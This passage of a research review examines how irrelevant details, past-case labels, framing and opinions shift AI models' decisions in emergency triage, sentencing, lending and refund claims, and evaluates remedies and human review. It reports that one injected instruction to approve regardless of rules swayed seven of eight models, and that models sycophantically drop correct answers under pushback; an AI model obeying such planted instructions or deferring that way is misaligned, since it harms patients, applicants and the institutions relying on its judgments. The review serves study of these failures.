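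The +0.8 therefore does not fairly measure how steady physicians are. The models' losses are more informative, because Qwen lost 13 points on cases where most physicians saw no reason to change their advice, which is hard to justify. DeepSeek-R1-32B also did badly, with a reported average loss of 14.2 points. However, its losses on the three questions average 10.9, so one of the paper's figures is probably wrong.

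The researchers gave the models one advantage by taking the majority of three runs as each model's answer. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the results do not show how a current model would compare with a doctor.

The physicians often disagreed even about the original cases. Three of them answered each question, and 9.5% of their answers differed from the majority, so they must have split two to one on about 28% of the questions. Two physicians who read the same text would therefore have disagreed on about 19% of the questions, on average.

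In MedPerturb (2025), an earlier dataset from the same team, physicians also reacted more than models to changes of format, such as turning a case into a model-written summary or conversation. Models reacted more to changes in the patient's sex and writing style. It is unclear which group these results favour, because a summary can leave out a symptom or make it seem less important, and a doctor who then gives different advice may be responding correctly.

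### Judges and a sympathetic defendant

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. With only about 15 judges for each defendant, the true difference could be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points.

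Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, and the defendant's portrayal did not. Law students had behaved the same way in an earlier run of the experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, including asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but none worked. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and the researchers edited, suggests that GPT-4o's strict adherence to precedent is "deeply embedded in its architecture".

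The later *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) makes that explanation unlikely. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored whether the result was just when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. People balanced law and justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy or predict a judge's decision made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

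A model's decisions can therefore depend heavily on the instruction even when they barely change with the defendant. This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the instruction, which the parties may never see.

The two studies also differ on precedent, which strongly affected GPT-4o in the war-crimes case but had little effect on the models Katz and Zamir tested. This may be because a precedent supporting a clear legal rule changes little when models already follow that rule.

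Ignoring sympathy is not necessarily good. Posner and Saran regard the judges' flexibility as a strength because it lets them depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also argue that GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided much as students did.

This argument is weak for the war-crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn chose legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant, and the judges did not mention them in their written reasons. A judge who departs from precedent for a good reason should normally be able to state it. Students may also be better at ignoring irrelevant facts even if they are worse judges overall.

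A judge can also follow a rule and object to it openly. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025) is a conversation between Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, and Rapoport, a law professor. Norton says that when the law compels a bad result, she would follow it, but might add a footnote explaining her objection or urge the higher court to reconsider. The parties then get a predictable decision, and the objection is on record for anyone who can change the rule.

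### Why judges followed the law only half the time

A second pair of studies used a less emotional case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a dispute over a car accident. Each acted as a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which gives the judge more discretion.

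Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave this case to newer models. GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. Posner said in a lecture that the judges' outcomes were inconsistent and that some judges made factual or legal mistakes (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, 2026).

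With two possible answers, judges could score 52% without deciding at random. If every judge chose whichever law favoured the plaintiff, about half would follow the law, assuming that the correct law favoured the plaintiff for about half of them, as the balanced design suggests. Klerman and Spamann found some bias towards plaintiffs, according to their summary in Lutzi's blog post *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman* (2023). They also found that judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's approach tended to use the place of the accident instead, which would count as an error wherever the two approaches gave different answers.

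The judges' errors may therefore come from shared habits as well as inconsistency. Some may not be errors, because Posner and Saran counted any departure from the expected legal outcome as an error, even where South Dakota's approach gave the judge some discretion.

GPT-5's perfect score is still impressive, but the test conditions favored it. Real judges have law clerks and usually more than 50 minutes to settle a technical question. Klerman and Spamann also published their experiment years before GPT-5's release, so the model may have seen a description of the case in training. Testing it on a new accident case with different states would show whether this affected its score.

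The experiment also weakens the claim that sympathy sways judges. Klerman and Spamann varied which party was more sympathetic, using twice as many judges as the war-crimes study, and found no evidence of an effect. Sympathy may matter more in a war-crimes appeal than in a dispute over which state's law applies, or the earlier study may have overestimated its effect.

### Emotional stories against explicit rules

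Chun and Elkins provide the best evidence that a clear rule can keep an emotional story from changing a model's decision. They tested eight models on nine cases, including the mortgage application from the first section. Emotional stories barely changed the models' decisions, although the models usually responded when a relevant fact changed.

When Chun and Elkins removed the prompts' instruction to ignore personal stories, the stories still raised approvals by only 1.0 point. When they removed the rules excluding personal stories and placed the story among the case facts, the increase was 2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to 5.8. They also tried unusual thresholds, such as a minimum credit score of 723, in case the models had memorised familiar ones. Three models decided all of these cases correctly, with or without the story.

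Chun and Elkins report that the effect is about 100 times smaller than in people. They measure it with Cohen's $h$, which compares two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The comparison assumes a human effect size of 0.3 to 0.8, which would raise an approval rate from 50% to between 65% and 86%. The models' effect size was 0.003.

However, no people decided these nine cases. The human figures come from reviews of older experiments, including 48 studies of jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. Courts often exclude evidence that bears on guilt, such as an improperly obtained confession. Ignoring such evidence may be much harder for a juror than ignoring a story unrelated to a credit score would be for a loan officer. Although the models' steadiness is well supported, this comparison doesn't establish the factor of 100.

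One result seems to contradict the main finding. Chun and Elkins had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write more persuasive stories for the same nine cases. The new stories shifted approvals by only 0.6 points, but the paper reports a flip rate of 43.2%, compared with 2.9% in the main experiment. The most likely explanation is that answers from different cases were paired by mistake. Three of the nine cases call for a favourable decision, so answers paired at random would disagree about 44% of the time ($2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3}$).

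The models were much less consistent when the added text was an instruction. One line telling them to approve regardless of the rules raised approvals by 51 points, and seven of the eight models complied. A bank would need to prevent applicants from adding such instructions to their files, even if their hardship stories were not a concern.

### Are models steady only when a rule decides?

A rule determines the outcome by stated criteria, such as a minimum credit score, while a standard, such as "reasonable" or "most significant relationship", requires judgment. If models are consistent when applying rules but not when applying standards, that would explain why hardship stories had almost no effect on mortgage decisions while a few added words changed medical advice.

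Models' answers varied in two studies where no explicit rule settled the question. Purushothama and colleagues got unstable answers about the ordinary meaning of insurance policies, and Bessis, Wills and colleagues found that the order of the evidence changed models' ratings of guilt. Chun and Elkins tested three cases with unclear criteria. The largest shift was 8.2 points, in an academic case that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", but its interval ran from −1.5 to 17.9, so the shift could be due to chance.

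Other findings do not fit:

- GPT-5 followed the law as reliably under South Dakota's standard as under Wyoming's rule.
- GPT-4o ignored sympathy in the war-crimes appeal, although the precedent was weak enough to leave room for argument.
- MedGemma lost only 1.3 points on the cases where the physicians' majority held, although no explicit rule decided them.
- Llama 3 8B shifted by 6.1 points in response to emotional stories in a set of immigration cases with explicit rules (interval 3.2 to 8.7).

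The effect of an irrelevant detail seems to depend more on how strongly the model already favours one answer than on whether the law uses a rule or a standard. For example, if a detail adds 0.5 to the score for "yes" at temperature 1, the probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 62% when "yes" and "no" started with equal scores, but only from 99.3% to 99.6% when "yes" was already ahead by 5.

A model that understands a rule is usually much more likely to give one answer than any other. A standard can leave several answers about equally likely, but some cases are clear even under a standard. For example, almost anyone would call it unreasonable to drive at night without headlights. Models can also consistently favor one answer to a question that the law leaves open, as the contract example below shows.

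Researchers could use the accident case to test this explanation. They could change facts such as where the drivers live until neither state clearly had the more significant relationship, then make one party more sympathetic. GPT-5 can already apply the standard when the answer is clear. If the explanation is right, sympathy should affect its decision only when the connections to the two states are nearly balanced. Running the same facts under Wyoming's rule would serve as a control, because the place of the accident would still determine the answer.

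### Why a small spread is not accuracy

Judges have a lot of discretion in sentencing, and their sentences for the same crime can vary widely. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from 123 retired judges with those from GPT, Gemini and Claude in two invented cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the paper treats as evidence that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

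This measure of accuracy strongly favours anyone whose answers vary little. Let the judges' sentences have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let a model's sentences have average $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The average squared distance from $\mu$ is

$$\sigma^2 \text{ for the judges} \qquad\text{and}\qquad s^2 + (m-\mu)^2 \text{ for the model}$$

A model that hardly varies will therefore score as more accurate than the judges whenever its average is within about one standard deviation of theirs. Suppose the judges average 8 years with a standard deviation of 3, and a model always gives 10 years. Every sentence the model gives is 2 years longer than the judges' average, but it still scores as more accurate because a typical judge is about 2.4 years from that average (assuming a bell-shaped spread).

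The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, but they argue that a model closer to the judges' average must also be closer to any plausible correct sentence. This would be true only if the judges' average were close to the correct sentence, and judges may share a tendency to be too harsh or too lenient. If the correct sentence in the example were 6 years, the model would be wrong by 4 years every time and a typical judge by about 2.9.

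The comparison of spread is also uneven, because the judges' spread comes from 123 people with different experience and views, while one model's repeated answers all come from the same system. In a fairer comparison, each judge would sentence the same case twice, far enough apart to forget the first answer, and different judges would be compared with different models.

Models can disagree strongly with each other. In Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, five leading models made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arises and the other party would receive full compensation. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

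By the formula for repeat-run disagreement, two runs of GPT-5 would never disagree on this question, and two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 would disagree about 7.5% of the time. A GPT-5 run and a Claude Opus 4.1 run would disagree 96.1% of the time. Each model looks consistent on its own, but the advice depends almost entirely on which one the user chooses. Unless both choices are equally good, at least one model must also give poor advice in most of these cases.

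### When many courts or hospitals use the same model

If 100 judges decide similar cases, some will be too harsh and others too lenient, so their errors will partly cancel out in the overall average. Suppose each judge's sentences are too long or too short by an amount that varies between judges with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is $\rho$. The standard deviation of the average error of $n$ judges is

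$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 12$ months and 100 judges, this standard deviation is 1.2 months if the judges' errors are independent and about 5.5 months if the correlation is 0.2. Some correlation is likely, since judges have similar training and can share biases, such as the lean towards plaintiffs in the accident case. If all 100 courts use one model with the same error in every case, the correlation is 1, so the errors don't cancel out and the standard deviation stays at 12 months.

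Even if judges' errors cancel out on average, some defendants still get sentences that are too long. But disagreement between judges can alert a lawyer or an appeal court to a mistake, and a second opinion can correct one. If three doctors each miss a certain kind of emergency 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will miss it only 2.8% of the time. If a model always misses the same 10% of these patients, asking it three times will not help any of them.

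The errors described earlier suggest that this is a practical problem. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the same asthma patient in most of its responses, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answers on the spacecraft rules every time. A patient who doubts one doctor's advice can ask another, but asking the same model again will often produce the same mistake.

One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct an error everywhere at once. Retraining hundreds of judges would take far longer and might not work. But someone has to notice the error first, which is harder when every court gives the same answer. An update can also introduce a new error in every court that uses the model.

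Private arbitration may face this problem before the courts do. In his lecture, Posner suggested that AI could become common there first, and pointed to a platform developed by the American Arbitration Association. If an arbitration company used one model for thousands of contract disputes, its choice of model could have as much effect as a change in the law, without approval from any legislature or court.

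The company could reduce the risk by running two models from different developers and sending cases to a human arbitrator when the models disagree. This would help only if the models made different mistakes, and models trained on similar texts may not. It could also save little work if the two models lean in opposite directions on a question. With GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, about 96% of cases like those in the contract experiment would still go to a person.

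## Why do irrelevant details change the answer, and what reduces the effect?

Researchers have shown more about which details change a model's answer than about why they do. Models clearly shift their answers towards the recorded outcomes of earlier cases and the opinions of other people, but most deeper explanations are still conjecture. No remedy tested so far works for every model. Hiding a detail stops the model from responding to it directly but can remove information the decision needs. Telling a model to be fair or careful helps some models and makes others worse.

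### Biased records

A model may learn from records of biased decisions to associate women, for example, with lower urgency. The Bordeaux study supports this for a model trained directly on nurses' decisions, because the model's bias against women varied with the nurse's sex and experience.

For general-purpose models, this explanation is still a conjecture. It also can't fully account for the results, since DeepSeek-V3.1 leaned against women on the Boston records while Nemotron-3-Super leaned slightly against men. To explain why the tilt against women grows with age in some models, Young and Matthews suggest that a model may attribute an older woman's acute symptoms to something harmless, such as muscle pain or anxiety, more readily than an older man's. Their prompt asked each model for a brief justification, so they could test this by counting how often those explanations appear for each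 sex.

### Fixation on the first complaint

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested whether models use what they learn later in a triage interview. The test used 425 simulated conversations based on Boston emergency records and 50 written by clinicians. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated urgency on the ESI scale after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and again at four later points.

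When the models read the full written record, their agreement with the correct level was between 0.59 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In the conversations, agreement was lower at every point and barely improved after the first four turns. Deleting later turns made almost no difference, while deleting the first four changed agreement by 0.02 to 0.21.

Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring on the chief complaint. But when they moved the first four turns to the end, all six models returned to their usual level of agreement once they had been given the whole conversation. The models therefore seem to depend on what the complaint says, not on whether it comes first.

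The models could find the later evidence. Claude and GPT-5.5 agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs in the later turns of the most urgent simulated cases, compared with 1.8 in the least urgent. Yet in the four open models, the probability $p$ of the correct level tended to fall as the conversation went on. Its geometric mean fell by a factor of 2.1 to 6.2 (the average of $-\ln p$ rose by 0.74 to 1.82).

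That average gives a lot of weight to confident mistakes. A fall in $p$ from 10% to 1% adds 2.3 to a case's value, while a rise from 50% to 90% subtracts only 0.6. The models may therefore have become surer of answers that were already wrong, without getting worse on most cases. The measurement uses the models' output probabilities and not their internal activity, so it shows that the models use later evidence poorly but doesn't explain why.

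Neglecting relevant evidence is a different fault from responding to irrelevant details. The two could be connected if models give so little weight to later text that an irrelevant detail in the opening lines has more influence. Researchers could test this by putting the same irrelevant remark in either the chief complaint or a later turn and comparing the effects.

### Earlier cases in the prompt

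Some systems retrieve similar past decisions and put them in the prompt to help the model decide consistently. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with refund and insurance-type claims. In one case, a customer who has played a game for three hours wants a refund because an update removed a feature the store had advertised. The policy guarantees refunds only for under two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion.

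DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved this request in one of six runs when it was shown no past cases. The researchers then added three past cases, each a near-copy of the request with a few facts changed. The model never approved the request when all three were marked "DENY" and always approved it when the same three were marked "APPROVE".

The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates for 65 such requests under nine public policies. The researchers picked requests that were close calls for this model. Without past cases, it approved 55.1%.

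| Decision recorded on the past cases | Facts of the past cases support approval | Facts of the past cases support denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna shifted by 33 points on the same requests, and Claude Haiku 5.5 by 31 points on a set of invented policies.

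The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases were shown without their decisions, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 points less often if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. A request with three hours of play may look weaker beside three requests that met the two-hour limit. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would approve as on those they would deny, so it isn't simply a correction towards the right answer, though the comparison is sometimes sensible.

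Following the recorded decisions is also partly reasonable. When a rule leaves room for discretion, an earlier decision on a nearly identical request is evidence of how the organisation uses that discretion, and courts follow precedent for similar reasons. But one wrongly recorded decision can lead to more wrong decisions. Even accurate records changed the outcome, since approval was below 55.1% in both cells where the recorded decisions matched the facts.

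The effect was much smaller when the past cases resembled a different request. In one such test, it was 11.5 points on the close calls and 4.0 points on requests that were mostly clear to DeepSeek. This fits the earlier finding that a detail rarely changes a decision unless the model is already close to switching. Yao and colleagues did not test clinical or legal cases, but a hospital that retrieves records of similar patients could face the same problem.

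### Opinions and familiar questions

Models also defer to opinions in the prompt, a tendency called sycophancy. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews several experiments on it. In one, asking "Are you sure?" led models to abandon correct answers. In another, users' opinions overrode the models' learned knowledge whether or not the users claimed expertise, and first-person opinions had more influence than third-person ones. *SWAY* (2026) describes a test, which included medical questions, in which objections that cited a source were the most effective at changing answers.

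Deference is reasonable when the person knows something the model doesn't. But if claimed expertise makes no difference, the model isn't weighing the opinion as evidence. Other work in the first review found that a source's authority matters, so this may depend on the model or the task. These experiments show that models defer, but not what in training causes it. This deference may help explain why a relative's remark affected ChatGPT Health's borderline answers.

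A model may also give its usual answer to a familiar kind of question without working through the case. This would explain why, in small models, recasting exam questions changed more answers than spelling out abbreviations did. It fits less well with the mortgage cases, where three models correctly applied unusual credit-score limits. Neither test shows how a model reached its answer, so this explanation is also a conjecture.

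### Hiding the patient's details

The simplest remedy is to remove the detail. In the emergency-record audit, Young and Matthews compared their plain prompt with one that hid the patient's name, age and sex, one with an instruction to ignore them, and one with a request for step-by-step reasoning. Each cell shows agreement with the hospital's triage level (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), followed by the flip rate when the patient's sex and name changed.

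| Model | Plain prompt | Details hidden | Told to ignore details | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60, 11.7% | 0.58, 0.5% | 0.60, 11.7% | 0.01, 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.54, 12.0% | 0.45, 11.9% | 0.51, 11.3% | 0.36, 57.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.50, 12.7% | 0.46, 13.5% | 0.43, 34.3% | 0.37, 46.9% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.46, 9.9% | 0.42, 4.8% | 0.42, 38.1% | 0.27, 46.9% |
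| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.44, 43.8% | 0.21, 63.5% | 0.37, 48.9% | −0.02, 63.9% |

Hiding the details cut Gemini's flip rate from 11.7% to 0.5%, but this result was almost inevitable because hiding them makes the two versions of a case identical. Nemotron's 63.5% flip rate therefore doesn't mean that hiding the details made the model more sensitive to sex.

The loss in agreement is more informative. Young and Matthews set 0.05 as the largest acceptable loss before testing the last three models. Gemini, Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano stayed within that limit, while DeepSeek lost 0.09 and Nemotron lost 0.23.

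Some of that loss may come from hiding age, which matters in triage. Young and Matthews therefore tested Gemini and DeepSeek with the name and sex hidden but the age restored. They report that flips against women again outnumbered flips against men in DeepSeek, by 1.25 to 1, and conclude that part of DeepSeek's bias comes through age.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the researchers compared each answer in this version with the model's answer to the original vignette, which still included the name and sex. If they had instead compared the male and female versions with only the age restored, the two texts would again have been identical, and any remaining tilt would have been due to chance. The 1.25 more likely reflects how DeepSeek's answers changed when the name and sex were removed. DeepSeek's agreement with the hospital's levels in this version would be a more useful result, because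 it would show how much of the 0.09 loss came from hiding age.

Hiding the stated details also leaves indirect clues in place, such as the arrival by ambulance that GPT-4o-mini treated as a sign of severity.

### Why hiding details fails when they are relevant

The triage rules depend on some of the details, such as age and sex, that a hospital might hide from the model. The criteria that Zhang gave GPT-4o-mini list a possible ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, as a reason for level 2. A model that doesn't know whether a patient with abdominal pain is a 25-year-old woman or a 70-year-old man can't apply that criterion properly. The rules in the prompt used by Srirag and colleagues treat a heart rate above 100 as a danger sign in an adult, but the limit for a six-month-old baby is 180.

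The Boston audit probably understates this cost. It left out children and pregnancy-related visits, where hiding age or sex would do the most harm.

Hiding a detail can also cause errors when the detail changes only the probability of disease. In the earlier example, the same symptoms meant a 31% chance of disease for a man and 17% for a woman. If equal numbers of men and women have these symptoms and the model doesn't know the patient's sex, the best estimate for everyone is about 24%. If the threshold for sending someone to the emergency room is 20%, the model would send everyone, including the women, who don't need to go. If the threshold is 25%, it would keep everyone at home, including the men, who should go.

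A hospital could instead run each case as both a man and a woman and use the more urgent answer. Apart from random variation between runs, this would remove any effect of the stated sex while keeping the patient's age. But it would double the computation, send more people to urgent care, and fail where sex should change the answer, so it best suits complaints for which doctors have agreed in advance that sex is irrelevant.

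### Telling the model to be fair or careful

Telling a model to ignore a patient's background keeps the facts in the prompt, but the effects are hard to predict. Young and Matthews told the models to judge only clinical severity and disregard age, sex, race and name. In Gemini, this cut the net shift against women from 1.7 percentage points to about 0.6, which could be chance, with no loss of agreement. In DeepSeek, the shift hardly changed (4.4 to 4.1 points).

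When the prompt included an instruction to ignore certain patient details, GPT-4.1-Nano went from almost no tilt to a tilt of about 4 points against men, and its flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction may draw attention to those details. They did not rerun identical cases under this prompt, so much of the extra flipping could be noise, but noise alone wouldn't produce a consistent tilt against men. The instruction was also medically doubtful, because a triage nurse shouldn't ignore a patient's age.

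Step-by-step reasoning lowered agreement in all five models and raised the flip rate in four. Some of the extra flips may be noise, which tends to grow with answer length. But in DeepSeek the net shift also roughly doubled, to about 8.6 points against women.

Gemini's flip rate stayed the same only because it assigned level 1, the most urgent, to 93% of patients. Young and Matthews think listing risk factors one by one pushed models towards greater urgency. This is plausible, but a scoring error could produce the same result. The prompt asked for four numbered steps, and a program that read the first digit of the answer would record level 1. Reading a sample of Gemini's answers would show which explanation is right.

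Bessis and colleagues tested three instructions meant to reduce the effect of evidence order on guilt ratings. The first told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, the second to take its time and reason meticulously, and the third to be ready to justify its rating from the case. The table shows how each instruction changed the order effect, in points on the ten-point guilt scale. Under the original instructions, the effect averaged about 1.5 points for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2 across trials with and without an interim rating.

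| Instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | −0.19 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Meticulous | −0.32 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Ready to justify | −0.16 (not significant) | +0.39 |

Asking GPT-4o to be meticulous removed about a fifth of the effect. Nothing tested reduced it in GPT-5.2, and asking that model to be ready to justify its rating nearly doubled the effect. The expert and justification instructions also made GPT-5.2's final rating depend more on whether it had given an interim rating.

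The models had to answer with only a number, so GPT-4o could not write out the careful reasoning it was instructed to do. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether deliberation would help. A more direct remedy would be to run the case with the evidence in both orders and average the ratings. This would cancel the order effect, although the average could still be too high or too low.

### Written criteria

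Models stayed steady on the mortgage cases, where an explicit rule settled the answer. Written criteria helped much less in three other studies. Zhang gave GPT-4o-mini the five ESI levels and told it to use only standard ESI principles, but about three quarters of the background topics still had an effect. Srirag and colleagues gave their models the full ESI procedure and told them to follow it exactly, but the models still made little use of later evidence. Yao and colleagues told their models to apply the policy to the facts, but the recorded decisions still moved approval by 30 points or more on close calls.

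The criteria in these studies still required the model to use judgment. An ESI level can depend on a prediction of how many tests and treatments a patient will need, and the refund policy allowed exceptions. Criteria should help most when they replace that judgment with something the model can look up or count. A hospital could write more criteria of this kind, but a rule precise enough to settle every case would sometimes be wrong for an unusual patient.

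Organisations that show a model past decisions can also check those decisions first. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each stored case again, from its facts alone, before showing the stored decision. When a quarter of the stored decisions were wrong at random, the check reduced the unwanted shift by an estimated 31% to 50%. This was short of their 70% goal and could be due to chance. The checking model also made mistakes, which influenced new decisions.

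A further analysis counted only shifts toward the wrong records. Using the records directly produced a shift of 18 points, compared with 10 or less after checking. Showing only the facts, without the recorded decisions, did about as well as checking (a shift of 3 points), but it did worse when the wrong records were the ones the system was most likely to retrieve.

### Changing the model itself

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to reduce the effect of framing inside the model. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to emphasise certain values, stress short- or long-term consequences, or use more vivid language. They tested three small open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Emphasising values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for plain rewording. Vivid language changed no more decisions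 than plain rewording.

These figures probably overstate the effect of framing alone. Most of the rewrites were designed to push the model away from its original choice, and some seem to change the facts. In one example, a post's "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which might justify a different decision about removing the post.

The researchers examined which words each layer of the model favoured to see where the answers diverged. Cases whose answers changed differed from the rest mainly in the last few layers, and stressing short- or long-term consequences brought out words such as "immediate". This is direct evidence about internal activity, but it only partly explains the effect, because any case that ends in a different answer has to diverge somewhere before the output.

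Their remedy, VALIGN, involves no further training. It changes the model's internal activity while it reads the case. The researchers ask the model what values guide its decisions and record the resulting activity as a direction $w$. They also find four directions, $v_1$ to $v_4$, along which activity changes most when a case becomes more vivid or its time frame shifts. If $h$ is the activity at one layer for the last token of the prompt, the method replaces it with

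$$h' = (h + \alpha w) - \sum_{i=1}^{4} \left[(h + \alpha w)\cdot v_i\right] v_i$$

The first term pushes the model's activations towards its stated values, with strength $\alpha$. The sum removes any component along the four framing directions. The method also instructs the model to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull.

The method lowered the average flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen2.5 7B, and from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral 7B. In a separate test, a one-sentence general instruction to rely on core values, placed in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the case), lowered the rate by 10.3 points in Qwen, 7.8 in Llama and 0.9 in Mistral. In Qwen, the instruction lowered the rate nearly as much as the method did. This matters for hospitals and courts that use commercial models, because they can change the instructions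 but not the models' internal activity.

Asking the models to be objective raised the flip rate to 51–53% in all three, and step-by-step reasoning raised it too. With two options, random answers would flip 50% of the time, so the objectivity instruction may have disrupted the models' answers in general rather than made them more sensitive to framing.

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One method trains the model on its own responses, so that it answers a prompt with a leading question as it would without one. The other trains the model's internal activity to match across the two versions of the prompt. Both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount.

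*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that consistency training makes models follow cues less but doesn't teach them which cues are relevant, so someone still has to decide that. A triage model trained to disregard relatives' remarks might ignore a relative who says the patient took twice the prescribed dose. Training would need to include both pairs in which the added remark should change the answer and pairs in which it shouldn't.

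### Testing before use and referring disagreements

The same instruction improved Gemini's answers but made GPT-4.1-Nano's worse, so a hospital can't rely on a remedy that worked on another model. It needs to run paired cases with the exact model, prompt and hosting service it will use, and repeat the test after updates.

The number of pairs depends on the size of the bias it wants to detect. For a flip rate $f$ and a net shift $d$, the number needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result is roughly

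$$n \approx \frac{7.84 f}{d^2}$$

Detecting a net shift of 4 percentage points takes about 590 pairs when the flip rate is 12%, and detecting a shift of 1 point takes about 9,400. A hospital that wanted separate results for chest pain and abdominal pain would need that many pairs for each.

A system could also test each new case as it arrives, by asking the model about two differently worded versions and referring the case to a person if the answers differ. If the versions differed only in the patient's sex, a system using DeepSeek would refer about 12% of the Boston cases, and one using Nemotron about 44%. Many of those referrals would come from noise, although a noisy answer is also a good reason for a person to review the case. The check would miss cases where the model gives the same wrong answer to both versions.

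Letting the model decide when to wait for more information looks less promising. Srirag and colleagues allowed their models to postpone the triage decision until they had read more of the conversation. Most models decided after reading a quarter or half of what followed the chief complaint. On a sample of 50 conversations, three clinicians tended to wait longer, and their agreement with the correct level was between 0.89 and 0.94. The best model's agreement was 0.30. Step-by-step reasoning and voting over repeated runs didn't fix the models' neglect of later evidence. A vote across the six models did no better, because they agreed with one another more than with the correct answers.

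### Can a person catch the errors?

Young and Matthews recommend that a clinician confirm every level 1 or 2 rating the model gives. They did not test this safeguard, and it would miss the error their study found. If DeepSeek places a woman at level 3 when she belongs at level 2, no clinician would be asked to confirm her rating. A hospital worried about under-triage also needs to review a sample of the patients rated less urgent.

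Reviewers also see only one version of each case. A level 3 rating for a woman may look acceptable if her case is borderline and the justification is sensible, and nothing in the file shows that the model would have given an otherwise identical man level 2. Reviewing cases one at a time can catch clear mistakes, but finding a bias of a few points requires paired cases or records from many patients.

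Review can also introduce errors. Suppose the model is wrong in a share $e$ of cases, reviewers correct a share $c$ of its wrong answers, and they wrongly overturn a share $o$ of its right ones. The final error rate is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)o$$

If the model is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers correct half of its errors but overturn 5% of its right answers, the final error rate is 9.5%, which is only slightly better than without review. If they overturned only 1% of its right answers, the error rate would be 5.9%.

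In the conversation study, clinicians agreed strongly with the correct triage levels, which suggests that they could fix many of a model's errors, but they worked without seeing a model's answer. A reviewer who sees a confident recommendation first may anchor on it. People also make many triage errors. Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff gave the wrong level to about a third of high-urgency patients.

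A trial of human review would have to measure both $c$ and $o$. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to see no advice, correct advice or wrong advice on the same cases, with the wrong advice taken from real model errors. Some clinicians would record their own judgment before seeing the model's, to test whether this protects them from anchoring. The same design would work for judges reading a draft decision. Some cases should be ones where an irrelevant detail changed the model's answer, because those errors come with plausible explanations and may be harder to notice.

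## What does the civilian evidence say about military decisions?

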